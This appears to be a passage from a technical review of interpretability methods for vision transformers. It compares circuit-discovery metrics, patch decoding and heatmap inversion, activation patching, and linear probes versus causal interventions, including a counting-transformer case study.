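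KL divergence also has the advantage of not requiring a chosen rival class, which matters more with 1,000 classes than with two names. When the full model is nearly certain of the target, the divergence is close to the negative log of the circuit's probability for the target. That probability depends on the target's logit relative to the other 999, so each of the three corgi edges could affect the divergence.

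The best evidence on which score finds better circuits comes from language models. Conmy and colleagues tested how well ACDC recovered the edges of circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand, measuring recovery on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Task | ACDC with KL divergence | ACDC with the task's own metric |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 0.869 | 0.589 |
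| Completing a date with a later year | 0.853 | 0.461 |
| Naming the next argument in Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.972 |

The name and documentation tasks used logit difference as their own metric, and the date task used probability difference. KL divergence did far better than these metrics on two tasks and about equally well on the third, even though the original researchers had not used it to find these circuits. But a gradient-based method in the same study did worse with KL divergence on the name task, scoring 0.789 compared with 0.836 for logit difference. Vision has no comparable set of hand-made circuits, so nobody can run this test on Vi-CD.

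### Class logits and CLIP scores are on different scales

Żukowska and colleagues set a pruning threshold for each class and model. The thresholds run from 0.016 to 0.072 for the ViT-B and from about 0.0005 to 0.001 for OpenCLIP. For Pembroke corgis, the threshold is 0.0613 for the ViT-B and 0.000457 for OpenCLIP, a ratio of 134.

This does not mean that an edge in OpenCLIP matters a hundred times less, because the two models' logits have different scales. A ViT-B's class vectors have no fixed length, so its logits can differ by many units. The paper describes OpenCLIP's logits as dot products between image and text embeddings. CLIP models scale both embeddings to length one, so these products are cosines and lie between −1 and 1.

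CLIP models normally multiply the cosines by a learned scale before the softmax. The scale is stored as a logarithm, and Hugging Face's CLIP documentation lists its initial value as 2.6592, which makes the initial multiplier 14.3. The original CLIP training capped the multiplier at 100. The OpenCLIP thresholds appear to be for effects on unscaled cosines. Multiplied by 100, they would range from 0.046 to 0.1 and overlap with the ViT-B thresholds, so a constant factor could account for most of the gap.

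Effects in the two models are comparable only as shares of a reference quantity, such as the drop in target score when the object is inpainted. If, for example, inpainting lowers the score from 15 to 5 in the ViT-B and from 0.30 to 0.20 in OpenCLIP, an effect of 0.05 in the ViT-B and one of 0.0005 in OpenCLIP are both 0.5% of the drop. These shares still describe different readouts, because the ViT-B's score comes from a trained class vector and OpenCLIP's comes from a prompt.

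Multiplying all the logits by a constant does not change the ranking of edges by logit effect, but it can change their ranking by KL divergence. For example, if the logits are cosine similarities of 0.30 for the target class and 0.18 for each of the other 999, the softmax gives the target a probability of 0.0011, barely above the 0.001 of a uniform guess. Multiplying the logits by 100 raises that probability to 0.994. Without this scaling, KL divergence would mostly measure small shifts among the other 999 classes.

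### The comparison of the two criteria

In an appendix, Żukowska and colleagues compare target logit difference with KL divergence, using 15 thresholds for each combination of criterion and model.

| Model | Range of KL thresholds | Range of target-logit-difference thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 0.00000005 to 0.00002 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| ViT-B | 0.00000005 to 0.2 | 0.005 to 0.1 |

The paper plots accuracy and sparsity for each target class but draws no written conclusion about which criterion did better. The caption also refers to circuits for typographic attacks, whereas the text describes class circuits. The comparison is therefore weak support for preferring logit difference.

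The very low KL thresholds for OpenCLIP are about what a nearly uniform distribution would produce, which suggests the scores were unscaled there too. If so, KL divergence was at a disadvantage on that model. On the ViT-B, the KL thresholds span a factor of four million and the logit thresholds a factor of 20. If they are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, neighbouring thresholds differ by a factor of about 3 for KL divergence and 1.24 for logit difference, so the search for a good KL threshold was much coarser. Two circuits of equal size and accuracy can consist of different edges, so accuracy and sparsity cannot show whether the two criteria pick the same ones.

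### Selecting by one metric and checking with another

Żukowska and colleagues specify that the metric for faithfulness should differ from the one used for pruning. They prune by logit, then measure how many target-class images the circuit still classifies correctly. A circuit selected on one score will tend to do well on that score, so a different score is a fairer test.

On the Python documentation task, Conmy and colleagues used KL divergence to select a 34-edge circuit that closely matched the hand-made one. The circuit's mean logit difference was −1.7, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so on average it favoured a wrong answer. Its KL divergence of 1.2 shows that the output changed a lot, but not that the preference reversed.

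On the ViT-B, Vi-CD found circuits that reached near-perfect accuracy with under 10% of the edges, or about 200. Żukowska and colleagues compared Vi-CD with two gradient methods. EAP applies attribution patching to edges, and EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted and clean inputs. EAP-IG needed roughly ten times as many edges as Vi-CD for similar accuracy, while EAP did little better than removing edges at random. Vi-CD also outperformed both on OpenCLIP.

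Much of this advantage probably comes from the procedure. Vi-CD measures each edge again on the pruned model, which takes at least one patched run per edge, while the gradient methods estimate all the effects in the unpruned model. But if "target logit difference" means a contrast between classes, the methods also differ in metric, since the baselines used the target logit alone. KL divergence would not have worked as the metric for a gradient taken at the clean run, because its gradient is zero there.

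Accuracy on the target class has a serious flaw as a test, because a circuit that answered "zebra" to every image would score 100%. Żukowska and colleagues partly address this by merging the circuits of two classes and running the result on images of both. They report that the merged circuits could tell the classes apart without further training, which a circuit that always gave the same answer could not do. For these and other later experiments, they chose thresholds or circuits that kept accuracy above 80%, so high accuracy there is partly a result of selection. The comparison with EAP-IG avoids this selection problem because it covers a range of circuit sizes.

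They also tested circuits by intervening on them. In a typographic attack, a word written on a photograph makes CLIP classify the image as the word instead of the object. To find the circuit responsible, they used the image with text as the clean input and the plain image as the corrupted one. For each component in the circuit, they averaged the difference in normalised activations with and without text to get a direction, then subtracted the part of the component's output along that direction.

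| Attack | Attack success before and after | Accuracy on clean images before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words around the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

These results use the intervention strength that cuts attack success by 90%. Because that cut was fixed in advance, the informative figure is the accuracy lost, which is small except for text around the border. Intervening on the same number of random edges reduced attack success less, and less consistently.

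A related test used captions with inserted weapon words. Applying the same procedure to weapon circuits lowered the rate at which CLIP retrieved these captions from 11.7% to about 5%. Applying it to random edges lowered the rate to about 9%, so about 40% of the improvement did not depend on finding the right circuit.

### How much disagreement is noise

Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search 20 times per class, each time with a different set of 128 images. They compared circuits by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits for the same class scored 0.6 to 0.8. At those scores, two circuits of equal size each lack 11% to 25% of the other's edges. The agreement is still far above chance, since two random circuits that each held 10% of the graph would score about 0.05.

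Across the runs, 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of the circuits for a class, presumably counting only edges that appeared at least once. Edges from attention heads were the least stable. Agreement rose steadily as the number of images per run increased from 8 to 128, so part of the variation comes from the choice of images. The rest may come from the order-dependent choice between redundant edges. Żukowska and colleagues suggest that the method samples from many plausible circuits instead of finding a single true one.

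Circuits with different edges may still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from language models for copying a sequence of tokens, varying only how common the tokens were. Rare and common tokens produced visibly different circuits. Yet edges found with one group of tokens also helped with the others, and in all but the smallest model, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Repeated runs on equally common tokens also gave different circuits that did the same thing. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the circuits for the two rules.

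These results set a baseline for comparing metrics. A similarity of 0.7 between a circuit selected by KL divergence and one selected by logit difference would not be evidence that the metric matters, because two runs with the same metric differ by as much. A similarity of 0.3 would be evidence if the circuits were about the same size. Size matters because a circuit of 100 edges and one of 200 cannot score above 0.5, even if the larger contains the smaller.

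A proper test would find circuits with both criteria on the same images, match them for size, and compare the overlap between the two criteria's circuits with the overlap between repeated runs of each criterion. It would then score each circuit by the other's criterion to see whether the edges that differ change what the circuit does. Żukowska and colleagues measured the variation between runs but not the overlap between criteria, so we still don't know how much the choice of metric changes a Vi-CD circuit.

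## Reading patch tokens with the class head

Vi-CD scores every intervention at the end of the network, where the class head reads the final CLS token. In most classifiers, the head reads only that token during training. But tokens at all layers are vectors of the same length, so a researcher can also apply the head to a patch token, or to the CLS token at an earlier layer, and get class scores without changing anything in the model. Language-model researchers call the equivalent technique the logit lens. *PatchLens* (2026) cautions that a logit lens shows what information is present in an activation, not what the model uses.

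Even for the CLS token, the class head's scores are harder to interpret at earlier layers than at the last. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* records the first layer at which the right class gets the highest score. If the right class scores low before that layer, the model may not have identified it yet, or may hold the information in directions that later layers convert into ones the head can read. Patch tokens add a further difficulty because the head may never read them.

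### Class scores for every patch

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied the head to patch tokens at every layer:

p = E · x

Here x is a token's state after some layer, E is the class head's weight matrix, and p is the list of class scores. (They call the rows of E class prototypes, but each row is a learned weight vector, not an average of images.) To measure how well a token reveals the image's true class, they defined

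class identifiability = 1 − (number of classes scoring above the true one) / (number of classes)

A score of 1 means the true class ranks first. With 1,000 classes, a token scores 0.99 even when the true class ranks eleventh, so the identifiability rate, the share of patch tokens that score exactly 1, is more informative.

Seven models were tested on images with outlines of the labelled object. After the last layer, the rate was 60.73% for a standard ViT-B/32, where guessing would give about 0.1%. Across the seven models, it ranged from 52.09%, for a model that averages its patch tokens instead of using a CLS token, to 90.35%, for one that distinguishes only 100 classes.

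In the ViT-B/32, 71.91% of patches on the object decoded to the true class, compared with 56.24% of background patches. When Vilas and colleagues removed the object's tokens from the input, 38.68% of the background tokens still decoded to the true class. So a patch of grassland can decode to "zebra" with no zebra in the input, presumably because the class vector also matches typical surroundings. When they instead blocked all attention between patch tokens, the rate fell to 0.12%, about chance. A patch's decoded class therefore depends almost entirely on information exchanged with other patches.

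These interventions measure their effect on how well patches decode, which may differ from their effect on how well the model classifies. The difference is greatest after the last layer, where the rates above were measured. In six of the seven models, the head uses only the CLS token, so replacing every patch token with noise at that point would not change the prediction, even though most patch tokens decode to the right class.

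Vilas and colleagues also found that 95.58% of images had at least one patch token that decoded to the true class, while the ViT-B/32 classified only 81.71% correctly. They conclude that misclassified images retain information about the right class. That is plausible, but the comparison favours the patches, because a 224-pixel image has 49 of them in this model and only one has to decode to the true class, whereas the model's prediction comes from the CLS token alone.

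Vilas and colleagues also compared their approach with linear probes, which they trained separately for each layer and token position. The probes decoded the class more accurately at some layers, but removing patches in order of their probe scores showed that these scores did not predict which patches mattered to the classification. This is a fair criticism of probes, but it does not show that the scores in p do better, because the ranking they compared with the probes came from a gradient rather than from the patches' own class scores. The gradient estimates how the CLS token's class loss would change if the token attended more to each patch.

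### Patches that decode backwards

People often use patch decoding to draw a heatmap of, for example, the "elephant" score over an image, and take the bright area as the evidence for the elephant. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) tested whether such maps can be trusted. They passed each patch token through the model's final normalisation and class head, as if it were the final CLS token, and used the logit of the true class as the patch's score. For CLIP and similar models, they instead used the cosine similarity to a prompt such as "a photo of an elephant".

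For each image they averaged the scores of the patches on the object (S_obj) and of those on the background (S_bg). The alignment score of a model is then

A = share of images with S_obj > S_bg

In the study, a model is aligned if A is at least 66.7%, inverted if A is below 33.3%, and unexplainable in between. For most models, the decoded layer was the second-to-last, whose patch tokens the CLS token can still read.

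Of 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, two were unexplainable and four were inverted. The inverted ones were two ViTs trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours weights where small changes barely raise the loss, and the two smaller versions of DeiT, a ViT with a different training recipe. The standard ViTs mostly scored above 97%. Four of the seven model types that Vilas and colleagues tested are also in this survey, and all four are aligned, so the earlier study happened to use models for which the method works.

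The inverted models classify as well as the aligned ones. The table pairs three inverted models with aligned models of the same size and patch size, all trained on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet.

| Size | Aligned model: A | Accuracy | Inverted model: A | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 16-pixel patches | 98.4% | 89.7% | 1.4% (DeiT) | 90.6% |
| Base, 16-pixel patches | 98.7% | 91.9% | 6.4% (SAM) | 92.4% |
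| Base, 32-pixel patches | 97.7% | 87.3% | 14.4% (SAM) | 89.1% |

The fourth inverted model, the tiny DeiT, reached 78.9%, compared with 82.2% for an aligned ViT of the same size trained on more data. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a model's accuracy that its heatmaps are inverted.

All 41 contrastive image-text models in the study were inverted, with alignment scores between 1.5% and 22.5%. In the original CLIP-B/16, the background matched the prompt better than the object did in 98% of images. Earlier researchers had noticed this inversion in CLIP and treated it as a defect to repair, but Schaffer and colleagues see no reason to expect patches to decode correctly.

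They also checked whether vector length could explain the inverted classifiers, because where logits are negative, a longer patch vector pointing in the same direction gets a lower score. The inversion remained with cosine similarity, with the small DeiT at 1.3% instead of 1.4%, and object and background patches had similar lengths.

The alignment score is also limited because it measures only which average is higher, not by how much. A model near 50% might have no difference between object and background, or strong differences that point opposite ways for different images. The latter is partly true of the large DINOv2 model. In its last layer, images of animals were close to the unexplainable range while other images were aligned, and in the layer before that, images of animals were inverted.

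### The DINOv2 head

DINOv2 complicates patch decoding. Its developers trained it without labels and added a linear classifier afterwards, and that classifier expects two vectors joined end to end: the CLS token and the mean of all patch tokens. Its logit for a class is

logit = w · CLS + u · mean patch + constant

where w and u are the two halves of the class's weight vector. To decode a patch, Schaffer and colleagues put it in the place of the CLS token and left the mean unchanged. The mean then adds the same amount to every patch's score, so it cancels in the comparison of object and background.

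The half w was always paired with the mean during training, so it might still have learned something unusual. To check this, a second head was trained on the CLS token alone for each of eight DINOv2 models. Accuracy stayed within one point, and the alignment score changed by at most 5.1 points, from 75.6% to 70.5% for one of the giant models. No model changed category. The odd results for the large DINOv2 models therefore don't come from how the head was adapted.

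Even after the swap, the patch scores are not effects, because the official head applies u to the last layer's patch tokens. A patch's direct effect on the logit is u · patch divided by the number of patches, while patch decoding computes w · patch. The two can differ in size and sign.

### One patch, two answers

Schaffer and colleagues prove that a classifier can be optimal and still have inverted patches. Their proof uses a one-layer transformer, in which every patch carries some positive amount of evidence for each class. The attention layer adds up the evidence from all patches, multiplies the total by a constant α, and adds the result to every token. The head then divides by α. Leaving out a logarithm and some constants, this gives

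CLS score = total evidence

patch score = total evidence + (patch's own evidence) / α

The CLS token starts with no evidence of its own, so α cancels and doesn't affect the model's answer. A patch token also keeps its original evidence, which attention never multiplied by α. When α = −1, attention reverses the sign of the evidence it writes to the patch token, and the head reverses the sign of everything it reads there. This restores the sign of the evidence from attention but makes the head subtract the patch's own evidence from the total.

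Suppose an image has three patches, showing a dog, some grass and a fence. The scores below are for dog and cat, in that order.

| Token | Own evidence | Decoded, α = 1 | Decoded, α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog patch | 6, 1 | 14, 5 | 2, 3 |
| Grass patch | 1, 1 | 9, 5 | 7, 3 |
| Fence patch | 1, 2 | 9, 6 | 7, 2 |
| CLS token | 0, 0 | 8, 4 | 8, 4 |

Both models output "dog", with totals of 8 for dog and 4 for cat. In the model with α = −1, only the dog patch decodes to "cat", yet the correct output depends on that patch. If a researcher replaces it at the input with a second grass patch, the total for dog falls from 8 to 3, the total for cat stays at 4, and the model outputs "cat".

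In the model with α = 1, the same patch decodes to the correct class, "dog", by 14 to 5. But replacing the patch token after the attention layer has no effect on the output, because the head reads only the CLS token.

The two studies' measures can disagree because Vilas and colleagues compare the scores of different classes at one patch, while Schaffer and colleagues compare one class's score across patches. In the example's α = −1 model, two of the three patches decode to the true class, an identifiability rate of 67%, even though the object scores lower than the background.

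The proof shows that inversion is possible without reducing accuracy, but it doesn't explain why SAM or contrastive training would produce it. In experiments on small transformers with artificial images, Schaffer and colleagues found that the result depended on how much the object varied relative to its background, and partly on the random seed. Three runs of one contrastive set-up that differed only in seed gave one aligned, one inverted and one unexplainable model. Researchers who want to use patch decoding therefore have to check each model. Trained probes show a similar gap between what can be decoded and what affects the output, and *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compares them with patching in transformers that count objects.

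### Patching one patch into a blank image

The class head can also score patches through their effect on the CLS token. *Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) does this with CAAP, which copies activations from the image into a run on a blank white image. CAAP overwrites the blank run's tokens at one patch position and its eight neighbours, from the first layer to two-thirds of the way up (layer 16 of 24 in a ViT-L). The remaining computation carries the effect to the CLS token, and CAAP records the CLS token's score for the class of interest.

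Repeating this for each patch gives a heatmap. The other blank tokens keep their stored values, so the patch can influence the CLS token directly but not through other patches. The score measures whether this small group of tokens is enough, without the rest of the image, to make the model recognise the class. It is neither the total effect nor the direct effect in the usual sense.

Izadi and colleagues tested the heatmaps by removing pixels in order of importance and, separately, restoring them in the same order to a blurred image. With a good map, the class score falls quickly in the first test and rises quickly in the second, so a larger gap between the two average scores is better. They compared CAAP with nine published methods and with pasting the pixels of the same 3 by 3 patches into a blank image.

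| Model | CAAP | Best published method | Pasting pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | 30.8 | 22.8 | 13.9 |
| CLIP-L/14 | 41.5 | 31.0 | 31.5 |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 37.0 | 28.5 | 29.6 |
| DeiT3-L/16 | 33.3 | 35.8 | 31.2 |

The last column is the difference between the two average scores that the paper reports for pasting pixels. The paper's own figures for this difference are lower (14.9 for CLIP, for example) and do not match those scores. Patching activations still beats pasting pixels on all four models, but by only 2 points on DeiT3. The advantage makes sense because patches depend heavily on each other, and a patched token already contains information from the rest of the original image, while a pasted patch has only blank surroundings.

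The heatmap is hard to interpret mainly because it shows the effect of each token's activations, which corresponds only approximately to the effect of the part of the image beneath the token. If a background token has absorbed information about the dog by layer 16, CAAP attributes the effect of that information to the background position. Izadi and colleagues stop patching at two-thirds of the depth for this reason, and their test scores were best when patching ended at intermediate layers.

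The removal and restoration tests also use CAAP's own readout, which may favour it. A more independent test measures how often a map's highest-scoring point lies on the labelled object. For CAAP, it did so in 73% of images with the ViT, 74% with CLIP and 83% with DeiT3, ahead of every other method. With DINOv2 the figure was only 41%, below the 52% for pasting pixels. This test is also biased, because a map that correctly shows the model relying on the background is counted as wrong.

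CAAP's top point was on the object in 74% of images for CLIP, but when Schaffer and colleagues decoded the patches of CLIP-L/14, object patches outscored the background in only 4.3%. The two studies used different images and measures, and may have used different class readouts for CLIP, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Still, the dog patch with α = −1 would lead us to expect this contrast, because it shows that a patch can decode badly and still drive the CLS token towards the right class.

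### Decoding into pictures

Patch decoding and CAAP both rely on the class head, so neither can show that an attention head contributes "striped" or "seen from above" unless those features happen to favour some class. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues, 2025) addresses this limit with the Diffusion Steering Lens, which turns a component's contribution into a picture. The paper uses a CLIP image encoder that is part of an image generator, so a decoder that converts its embeddings into images already existed.

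To visualise one attention head, they run the encoder on a real image and on random noise, then set the head's output in the noise run to

noise output + 100 × (image output − noise output)

Holding the outputs of all later heads and MLP blocks at their noise values isolates a head's direct effect. The resulting embedding is then passed to the decoder. If the head contributes information about a snake, the decoder should produce a picture of something like a snake.

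Takatsuki and colleagues checked the pictures by ablating heads. Removing heads whose pictures resembled the input tended to change the final embedding more, measured by cosine similarity. Some of these heads had little effect, perhaps because later layers compensated. In another test, they pasted a flower onto photographs and used a vision-language model to pick out the heads whose pictures showed a flower. Removing those heads brought the embedding closer to that of the original photograph than removing random heads did.

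The method doesn't need a fixed list of classes, but a person or a model still has to interpret the pictures. Multiplying the difference by 100 also pushes the activation far outside its normal range, and the decoder can add details of its own. Takatsuki and colleagues acknowledge both problems and leave visualising patch tokens to future work.

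## A counting transformer: what a probe can read against what changes the answer

A class head scores only the classes it learned. To measure anything else, such as depth or the number of objects, a researcher can train a probe on the model's activations. If the probe reads a property accurately from a token, the token contains that information, but the model may not use it there. Huang and Chang tested whether it does in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, using a vision transformer that counts.

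The model is a ViT-B/32 trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on synthetic images of squares and rectangles, with a ten-way class head for the counts 1 to 10. Each square fills exactly one patch, each rectangle fills three, and all other patches are empty, so every patch token starts out belonging to a single object or to the background. Counting the filled patches would give wrong answers, because a rectangle counts as one object. The model reached 100% accuracy on training and test images.

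### Six patches between two images

The basic experiment uses a clean image with a square and a rectangle, and a corrupted image without the rectangle. The model answers 2 for the clean image and 1 for the corrupted one. Huang and Chang patched activations between the two runs, one layer at a time, and scored each result by the logit for 2 minus the logit for 1. When this score changes sign, the higher logit has switched from one count to the other.

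They patched the rectangle, the square and the CLS token, each in both directions. Copying the rectangle's activation into the corrupted run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying the empty patches from its location into the clean run changed it from 2 to 1, but only in early layers. Swapping the CLS token also moved the answer in the expected direction both times, but only in the final layers.

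Swapping the square's activation in the middle layers changed the answer, which is surprising because both images contain the square, so the swap neither adds nor removes an object. The activation from the two-object run raised the answer from 1 to 2, and the one from the one-object run lowered it from 2 to 1. The square has the same pixels and position in both images, so its token starts out identical in the two runs. Whatever the swap transferred must have reached that token through attention.

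For the probes, they sampled one object token and one background token from each image, along with the CLS token, and trained linear classifiers to predict the image's total count. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. The table compares the results by depth.

| Layers | Patching the rectangle | Patching the square | Probe on object tokens | Patching the CLS token | Probe on the CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
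| Early | Flips the answer | No flip | Low accuracy | No flip | Low accuracy |
| Middle | No flip | Flips the answer | Rising, still inaccurate | No flip | Rises above 90% |
| Final | No flip | No flip | Above 90% | Flips the answer | Above 90% |

Huang and Chang suggest, in an account they call preliminary, that attention gradually moves the count from the object tokens to the CLS token. On this account, the CLS token already holds a fairly accurate count in the middle layers, but later layers are still writing to it, so a patched count doesn't last. By the final layers the transfer is complete, and changing an object token no longer changes the answer.

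### Larger counts

They also tried images with three and four objects. For the results in the table, they patched only objects present in both images, like the square above. Layers are numbered from 0 to 11.

| Clean image | Left in the corrupted image | Answer before and after patching | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 objects | Rectangle | 1 → 2 | 7–8 |
| 3 objects | Two squares | 2 → 3 | 6–9 |
| 4 objects | Rectangle | 1 → 2 | 6–8 |

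Only the pair with two remaining squares recovered the full count. Patching in missing objects as well did not reliably help. With three objects, adding one missing square to the rectangle still gave a count of 2. With four, adding one missing square gave 3 at layers 6 and 7, but 2 at layer 8 and 1 from layer 9 on. Adding two missing squares never gave 4.

In all three rows, and in the original two-object pair, patching the shared objects raised the answer by exactly one, whether one, two or three objects were missing, so it restored the full count only when one object was missing. Perhaps a middle-layer object token records that other objects are present, but not how many. That would explain why patching these tokens can change the model's answer from 1 to 2 while a probe for the exact count does badly.

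If so, part of the mismatch arises because the patches test a choice between neighbouring counts, while the probes test a choice among ten. A probe trained only to separate images with one object from images with two might do much better on the same tokens.

The low probe accuracy may also have a statistical cause. Training used 75% of the dataset's 1,000 images, so each probe learned from about 750 tokens of 768 numbers. With so few examples, a linear classifier can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, and may generalise badly even when the information is there. The accuracies above 90% on held-out images are therefore more informative than the low ones. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) gives another reason not to equate low accuracy with absence. It found that a linear probe could hardly read object and colour information in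 the vision part of two vision-language models, but that this information became readable again in their language layers.

The results for the final layers are partly inevitable because the class head reads only the CLS token. The layers just before the last are the informative ones, since attention there could still carry a patched count to the CLS token. In the four-object image, the effect had already disappeared by layer 9.

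Redundancy could also explain this. By the final layers, background tokens also contain the count, so patching one object leaves dozens of tokens with the old answer. Replacing all the patch tokens at once would settle whether redundancy is the cause. *Getting to the Point* (2026) did this in Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, while it counted objects. Replacing all the image tokens in earlier layers changed the answer, but replacing them in the final layers had almost no effect, so the late image tokens are unused, at least in that model.

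Huang and Chang studied one synthetic task and one checkpoint. They patched 20 image pairs and described the pattern as general, without reporting how often or how strongly it held. Objects in photographs rarely fit the patch grid, and a model from another training run might move the count to the CLS token at different layers. These limits matter for any claim about how vision transformers count, but much less for the claim that probe accuracy can mislead, because one clear counterexample is enough to establish it.

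### Probe accuracy as an importance score

Researchers use probes in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is to train a probe at each layer or token and treat its accuracy as a measure of importance. This involves no intervention, and the counting experiment is direct evidence against it. Probe accuracy would rank the final-layer object tokens near the top, above the middle-layer object tokens, even though changing the final-layer tokens doesn't change the answer.

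Probe accuracy can also be too uniform to rank layers. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probe accuracy was 100% at all 32 layers of the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B, while intervening had the largest effect at layer 5.

But probing and patching sometimes agree. Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, trained a small model to count black stones on a Go board. Their probe detects whether a token contains a black stone, and the number of detections gives a count. On boards with up to 49 stones, the model's training range, masking one to five of the detected tokens lowered the model's answer by exactly the number masked.

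Beyond that range, the probe still counted correctly up to 120 stones, but the model's own accuracy fell to zero at 50. The model therefore used the same readable information on some boards but did not turn it into a correct answer on others. The agreement on smaller boards probably arises partly because the probe reads whether a stone occupies one patch, a local fact that the model needs from that token. Huang and Chang's probes instead looked for the total count in every token.

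### A probe as the readout for patches

The other way is to train one probe on the model's final representation, freeze it, and use it to score patches made upstream. For a linear probe with weight vector w,

effect of a patch = w · z(patched) − w · z(original)

where z is the final representation. The patch provides the causal test here, and the probe only turns its result into a number. The counting experiment does not tell against this, since its own readout, the class head, has the same form, though the class head also produces the model's actual answer.

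The experiment gives a reason to be careful about where to put the probe. A probe on the final object tokens would be over 90% accurate and could register large effects from earlier patches, but it would measure changes in tokens that no longer affect the answer.

*From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) used probes as readouts in a ViT-B/16 trained only to classify images. At each layer, a linear probe learned to predict how far away the surface in each patch was. For 20 pairs of images with very different depths, Sanghavi replaced only the part of an activation that lay along one layer's probe direction, then measured how much the predictions of later probes moved towards the other image's depth. An effect of 1 means they moved as much as the full shift at the patched layer.

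| Patched layer | Effect one layer later | Effect at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.121 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.535 | 0.057 |
| 8 | 0.764 | 0.181 |
| 11 | 0.483 | 0.483 |

Sanghavi concludes that the model partly recomputes depth at every layer instead of carrying it forward. That may be right, but each layer has its own probe, and different probes can read depth along different directions. If they do, the score would fall from one layer to the next even if the model copied the patched part unchanged. The last column uses the same probe throughout, so its entries are easier to compare, although the patched directions still differ.

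A related test in the same paper shows how circular a probe readout can become. Sanghavi removed the probe's direction from every activation and found that the probe's error rose by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer. But if h is an activation and ŵ is w scaled to length one, then

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ, so w · h′ = 0

The fixed probe now predicts the same depth for every patch, whatever the model does. The size of the rise depends on how far that constant is from the true depths. Removing a random direction had little effect at most layers, which is also expected because a random direction in 768 dimensions barely overlaps with w. Sanghavi acknowledges that the test shows what the probe depends on, not whether the model uses depth to classify.

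### What the probe has learned

A probe may learn something that accompanies its target instead of the target itself. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, demonstrated this on ResNet50, a convolutional classifier, with 148 visual concepts such as "horse". They trained a normal probe for horses and collected images without horses that it labelled as containing one. They then trained another probe to distinguish these images from others without horses.

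The new probe was trained without any labelled examples of its concept. Across all the concepts, such probes averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for normal probes and 50% for guessing. The average cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear together.

Using such a probe as a readout would lead us to credit components that have little to do with the concept. If the horse probe partly responds to grass, patching a component that carries information about grass changes the "horse" score, and we can't detect the mistake from that score. High held-out accuracy doesn't rule out this problem if the test photographs also show horses on grass.

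The clearest measurement of the consequences comes from a language model, Gemma-2-9B. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness using a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into many separate features. They removed 16 features at a time and measured both the probe's score and the model's true-or-false answers.

| Features removed | Relative change in the probe's score | Answers that flipped |
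|---|---|---|
| Important to both the probe and the model | 0.05 | 13% |
| Important to the probe only | 0.24 | 6% |

The features important only to the probe matter about five times as much as the other group when measured by the probe's score, but about half as much when measured by the model's answers. Tiwari and colleagues chose the two groups to bring out this contrast, and judged importance to the model by the gradient of its answer, so a typical set of features might differ less. Still, a probe readout can reverse a ranking even when the intervention itself is sound.

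### How flexible the probe should be

A flexible probe can compute a property that the model never computed. One check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. Sanghavi's best depth probe had an average error of 0.88 metres, compared with about 1.07 metres for the best probe on a random network. Even the probe on the random network did better than always guessing the average depth, probably because the bottom of an indoor photograph tends to show nearby floor. Only the improvement over the random network reflects what the model learned. A nonlinear probe with 257 times as many parameters did slightly worse than the linear one, so extra flexibility wasn't the source of the depth signal.

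However, a probe can also be too simple. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) used probes to predict whether two image patches belong to the same object. Their linear probe gives each patch a score and adds the two, so it cannot compare them. A quadratic probe, which multiplies features of one patch by features of the other, reached 90.2% accuracy on DINOv2-Large, where always answering "different" would score 72.6%. A researcher using only the linear probe would have missed much of this information and the effect of any intervention that destroyed it.

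*Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) finds that two patches of the same object become less likely to register as belonging together the farther apart they are, a pattern that even the better probe's accuracy does not show. A patch's effect on such a readout would therefore depend on which pairs the researcher scored.

### Activations the probe has never seen

Patching can produce activations unlike the ordinary ones a probe learns from. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a disc of radius 1 that contains all natural activations. Taking the first coordinate from a point at the right edge and the second from a point at the top edge gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They also found that three common intervention methods caused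 activations in real models to diverge from the natural distribution.

Such a departure doesn't change the model's output if it lies along directions that later layers don't respond to. But a probe responds to different directions than the model's own head does, so a shift that doesn't change the model's answer can still change the probe's score.

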